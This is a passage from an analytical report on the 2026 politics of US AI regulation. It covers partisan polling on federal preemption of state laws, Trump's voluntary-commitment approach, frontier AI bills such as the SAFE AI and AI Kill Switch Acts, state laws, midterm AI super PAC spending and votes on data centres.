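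Chance matters as well. When a share a of a group chooses one answer and a share b chooses another, the margin of error on the lead between them is

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √( d × (a + b − (a − b)²) / n )

where n is the size of the group and d the design effect, as before. If 350 of the institute's respondents had voted for Trump and d were 1.5, the margin would be about 10 points, so their 18-point lead against preemption is probably real. Demand Progress's 6-point lead among Republicans is not as secure. If its poll included as many Republicans as Democrats, the margin would be about 7 points even with no design effect.

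Republicans can oppose a ban on state AI laws and still prefer federal rules. In Politico's May 2026 poll, 59% of Trump voters said the federal government should set the rules for AI, and 24% said the states should. Harris voters gave similar answers (51% and 27%). Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and leave AI to the market. Many Republicans seem to reject preemption because it would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which was also Blackburn's complaint.

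An experiment by Toscano and Stone suggests that Republicans' views also depend on who runs their state. In a survey of almost 6,200 voters, published by the Institute for Family Studies in January 2026, they described a hypothetical congressional candidate to each respondent. They randomly assigned the candidate a party and one position: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits to generate power for data centres. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because the positions were assigned at random, differences between the answers come from the positions rather than from who saw them.

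In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who backed federal preemption of state AI laws, but in the states where he did worst, they favoured such candidates. Self-interest could explain the difference, because preemption would protect Republicans in California from laws that Democrats write but deprive Republicans in Tennessee of laws that their own party wrote. Nationally, Republicans were close to neutral, which does not fit well with the brief's claim that voters of both parties prefer candidates who oppose preemption. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of their reactions than of election results.

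The same survey asked voters to judge quotations without naming the speakers. Hawley's warning about working people won 44% agreement. Sacks's call to remove red tape won 35%, with 21% disagreeing, and Andreessen's statement that AI is a moral obligation split voters almost evenly, 32% to 31%. These figures cover all voters, so they show that the populist message is popular overall, but not which message Republicans prefer.

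Trump's strongest supporters are less populist about AI than the movement's best-known figures. During the November 2025 dispute, a representative of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants safeguards on the technology, told reporters, "MAGA is not for this". But in Politico's poll, Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement were less likely than his other voters to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (42% against 51%) and more likely to say the administration had done enough to keep the country ahead (55% against 43%). In an October 2026 CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% preferred a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). But only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

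Most Republicans now call themselves MAGA. The share rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026, according to Economist/YouGov polling cited by Brookings (2026). The institute's preemption polls group all Trump voters together, so they cannot show whether MAGA voters side with Bannon or Sacks on preemption.

### Trump's position in 2026

Trump has gone back and forth on how dangerous AI is, but he has consistently preferred voluntary arrangements to binding rules. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order asking developers to submit their models for a government review of security risks, according to the Star-Telegram. Companies could decline. The order partly addressed the concerns of people worried about dangerous models without creating the licensing system that the tech right feared.

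By September, Trump was dismissing the worries themselves. In Ireland on the 13th, he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen, and said "Whoever wins AI wins". He went on to call the warnings a "hoax" and argued that regulation would disadvantage American developers against China, ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports. Some Republican candidates did not follow him. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to slow development so that government could catch up. Ken Paxton, its nominee in Texas, campaigned on lawsuits against social media companies and limits on how AI bots interact with children, though he took no position on the new safety warnings.

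On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone had softened since September, but the commitments were still voluntary.

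Many Republican voters are undecided about Trump's handling of AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, found in mid-September that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were unsure. Republicans favoured prioritising safety over innovation by 73% to 18%, but more of them thought Trump prioritised innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Many seem to disagree with his priorities without holding it against him. In *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028*, Mills and Curi (2026) describe Republican politicians as caught between this worried base and a president who has embraced the industry.

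### Does distrust of Big Tech lead to support for regulation?

Distrust of large technology companies is not distinctively Republican. In a June survey of 3,488 adults that Pew published in November 2026, 69% said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). The figure was 71% among Republicans and 69% among Democrats, including people who lean toward each party (*Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power*, 2026). The survey's overall margin of error was 1.8 points, so the 2-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

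The Blaze's *78% of Americans believe social media companies wield too much power* reports that 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats held that view in Pew's 2024 survey. Over the next two years, the share fell by 13 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. Between the two surveys, Trump returned to office and several technology executives drew closer to him, which may have reassured some Republicans. The partisan gap has shifted further on AI companies, with Democrats more sceptical of them than Republicans in Pew's February 2026 survey.

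More Republicans than Democrats are suspicious of those who control information. In the June 2026 survey, 69% of Republicans said news organisations had too much political power, compared with 43% of Democrats. This fits the complaint about censorship, which concerns how companies treat conservatives as well as how large the companies are.

People who think a company is too powerful may still not want the government to oversee it. Change Research (2026) asked 1,991 adults in late 2025 whether the US government should have a role in overseeing or regulating major social media platforms. Republicans opposed this by 52% to 37% and Democrats by 58% to 30%. Conservative distrust of government cannot fully explain this opposition, because Democrats were more opposed. As with confidence in the government to regulate AI, opposition may depend on who is president.

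Republicans showed a similar reluctance under a Democratic president. The share of conservative Republicans who wanted less regulation of large technology companies rose from 11% in 2021 to 36% in 2022, according to The Verge's account of Pew's surveys. The surveys also found that most people thought platforms probably censored political views. Conservatives who believe that companies silence the right have little reason to give officials from the other party more power over those companies.

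Opposition weakens when a rule has a narrow purpose, especially protecting children. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) reports that supporters of the ban outnumber opponents in both parties, although a ban restricts people more than oversight does. In Toscano and Stone's survey, about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and Trump voters favoured candidates who agreed. Liability may suit people who distrust regulators, because courts can apply it after harm occurs and no official has to approve a product first. Even so, Republican support for government tests in the Maryland survey suggests that many Republicans will accept an official's approval when its purpose is clear.

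## Do elected officials differ more than their voters?

Republican voters are more willing to have the government test AI models than Republican leaders in Congress have been to hold a vote on it. It is harder to tell whether rank-and-file Republicans in Congress also differ from their voters. Without a general AI law, there are few congressional votes to compare with the polls, and the best evidence is often which members have sponsored or cosponsored a bill.

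### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also lists two older bills, each led by a Democrat and a Republican.

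| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for harm that models do to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licence for each advanced model before release, with testing by independent organisations |
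| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Testing by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory federal evaluation, and no deployment without it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |

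The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could use these powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

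The sponsors of the bipartisan AI safety bill defend it differently. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. She adds that the bill gives them clear rules and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

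Hawley, a Republican, also sponsored an earlier bill for compulsory testing. Under the programme described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model, even as open source, without complying. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the kill switch bill in July. The bill would require something like the "off switch" that large majorities of both parties wanted in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

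The three newest proposals have four Democratic lead sponsors and one Republican, while Republican voters in the same survey were as likely as Democrats to support a bill requiring safety tests. The sponsorships are weak evidence that officials are more divided by party than voters. The five sponsors are about 1% of Congress, and leading on a bill takes more commitment than supporting one in a survey. Republicans also have an obvious reason not to sponsor a bill that a president of their own party would probably dislike. The study of legislators described earlier found more agreement between the parties than these sponsorships suggest.

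Party leaders matter more than sponsors at this stage because they decide what reaches a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, let the House leave for a six-week recess in September without acting, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He did not reject every rule, but he warned against writing rules that Congress did not yet understand and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and AI company heads to meet first, according to Basu. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks.

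Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### What states under each party have passed

Republican and Democratic states have both passed AI laws, but the laws tend to cover different things. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois, another state under Democratic control, passed its own frontier bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

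Republican states have focused more on particular harms. A 2025 Texas law bans building or deploying AI systems in order to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and has separate rules for mental health chatbots. Florida requires disclaimers on some political advertisements made with AI, but has not adopted DeSantis's broader "bill of rights".

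The votes were less partisan than this contrast might suggest. The Texas law passed almost unanimously, and only one New York state senator voted against the RAISE Act. The votes in California and Utah are less informative, because the dominant party in each state can pass a law on its own.

Utah also came close to adopting a rule like California's. A Republican bill there would have required published safety plans for frontier AI, but the White House opposed it. Some of the difference between Republican and Democratic states may therefore come from pressure from Washington rather than Republican legislators' own preferences.

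### How Democrats have moved

Trahan's bills show the change among Democrats most clearly. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Two other Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, supported it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

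Trahan and Obernolte worked together again on the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Obernolte's office said its uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not a sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. His absence may be related to that change, since a single national standard was one of his arguments for the original bill.

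Democrats who may run for president are also talking about technology far more than before. The research firm Upswing studied 21 of them for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. It examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 1 January to 15 October 2026. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

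These counts measure attention, not support for any rule. Many of the mentions concerned data centres and phone bans in schools. Politicians who post more about everything before a campaign will also post more about technology. Upswing did not count Republicans' mentions, so the study cannot show whether Democrats moved further than Republicans did.

Democratic officials agree more on the urgency of regulating AI than on how to do it. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the party, want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, asked for a bipartisan committee with the power to compel evidence. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and compared the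 present moment with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

Other Democrats have been reluctant to confront the industry. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, who blamed this reluctance on big money, timid leaders and short-term campaign thinking. All five wanted a more aggressive party, so their account leaves out the case for restraint. A Democrat might support lighter rules to win Republican votes, or because small companies would struggle with strict ones. Subramanyam, for instance, founded a caucus with the Republican Russell Fry that aims to start work on a federal framework and give small AI businesses a say in it.

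Some Democrats also benefit from industry money. Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by venture capitalists and the president of OpenAI, has a separate arm for supporting Democrats and backed Jared Moskowitz, a congressman from Florida. The network's support does not by itself show what a candidate thinks about any particular rule.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job (Labow). The Democrats' 2-point lead is within its margin of error of about 4 points, calculated with the formula used earlier for a lead between two answers. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, so many people were unhappy with the president without trusting Democrats more on AI.

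Polls of likely voters the week before gave Democrats an advantage. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* called the advantage significant, based on a telephone and online survey of 1,074 likely voters. YouGov also found that likely voters trusted Democrats more, according to Mills and Curi. These polls were taken only a few days apart from AP-NORC's, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

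A more plausible explanation is who answered. Adults who seldom vote tend to have weaker ties to either party, and leaving them out removes many people who would trust neither party. In 2026, excluding them probably also made the sample more Democratic. In September, Rasmussen found Democrats 8 points ahead in the race for Congress, and ahead even on national security, so part of their lead on AI may have been a general preference for the party.

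Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and more chose that than chose either one. If a poll pushes the same people to choose a party, weak preferences can produce a clear lead. Winsor cites a Navigator poll of political battlegrounds in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the impact of Big Tech, social media and AI. The Democratic lead among likely voters may be real, but it doesn't seem to reflect much confidence in the party's AI policy.

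### AI money in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, in the first general election in which groups focused on AI spent heavily. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to Gage, these super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from the tech right.

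Much of the money on both sides came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier companies and supports candidates in both parties. Leading the Future, whose main donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, favours one federal law in place of state laws. Its supporters would describe this as sensible regulation, while its opponents would describe it as a way to avoid regulation.

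The results followed party more closely than they followed positions on AI:

| Spending group | Candidates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First network | Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Public First network | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer and Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future | Republicans Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | All three lost |
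| Leading the Future | Moskowitz, a Democrat | Won |

Florida's 25th district is the most useful case because Public First backed Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, the Democrat, reversing the two networks' usual party roles. If support for AI safety had outweighed party, Singer should have gained from it, but Moskowitz won. The candidates also differed in many other ways, so one race can't settle the question.

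Spending was not always a good guide to a candidate's views either. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI development, spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, a losing candidate in Michigan, although he had said in September that development should slow down.

Two Democratic-leaning groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against 10 candidates they associated with the industry, and all 10 lost. Adding the two groups' targets together gives 11 because both targeted the Ohio Republican Jon Husted. Nine of the 10 were Republicans, and the national swing may help explain their losses, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. The loss of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to explain that way because he was a Democrat.

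Exit polls suggest the economy was the main cause of that swing. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose own finances had worsened, voted for Democrats. AI may still have changed some votes, but the results alone cannot show how many.

### Votes on data centres

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Both results may come from the same exit poll, because the television networks have usually shared one. Voters can also call any number of issues major. In Navigator's October poll, far fewer people put AI among their top five priorities.

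CBS found that large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most Republicans were opposed too, even though they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS also says that the opposition helped Democrats, since most opponents of data centres voted for them. But if Democrats won 54% of all votes, they would also win 54% of the opponents even if data centres changed nobody's vote. A better test would compare how far similar places with and without a proposed data centre have swung since 2024.

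Voters in 10 states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These places were not a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. But together with the exit poll, the results make it difficult to call opposition to data centres a Democratic cause.

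Positions on data centres are weaker evidence about AI regulation. People can worry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills, water, noise or farmland without having an opinion on whether companies should test their models. MAGA supporters in October's CNBC poll, for example, mostly favoured continued AI development but leaned against a data centre near home. Conversely, someone who wants strict testing might welcome the tax revenue from a local data centre.

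### Does partisan campaigning harden the other side?

Groups that want stronger AI rules disagree about whether to make the issue a Democratic cause. Public First wants both parties to take it up. Guardrails Alliance wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, which a former Harris campaign official helps lead, wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

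The risk of the partisan approach is that if Democrats campaign on AI safety for long enough, Republicans who now favour testing may come to see it as a Democratic policy. Republican representatives would then have less reason to support testing, and more to fear in a primary if they did. Climate change is a precedent, as Republican and Democratic opinion on it moved far apart while environmental policy became part of what each party stood for.

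*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gets the effect backwards for a popular policy. A politician who adopts a position that most people already hold looks better without making the position look worse. The post's main examples are tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, two unpopular policies on which Trump retreated after intense partisan criticism. It adds that when Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they agreed with him despite disliking him. On this view, Democrats should campaign loudly because doing so makes inaction more politically damaging for Trump, and donors should also fund right-wing groups.

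These are selected cases, and they mostly concern policies whose effects people could see. Support for AI rules is broad but may not be firm, and party cues can most easily change opinions that people have barely considered. The two sides are also partly talking about different people. Pressure can push a president to give way while making that president's voters more hostile to the cause, and a campaigner might accept that hostility to win the concession.

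Events in 2026 fit either account. Republican voters did not turn against regulation between Annenberg's two surveys, but the second ended in July, before much of the Democratic campaigning. Trump softened his tone in the autumn, but employees of AI companies were giving public warnings at the same time, so Democratic criticism was not the only pressure. After the election, Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should address voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. The partisan strategy is meant to produce that response, but Moran had already co-sponsored the kill switch bill in July.
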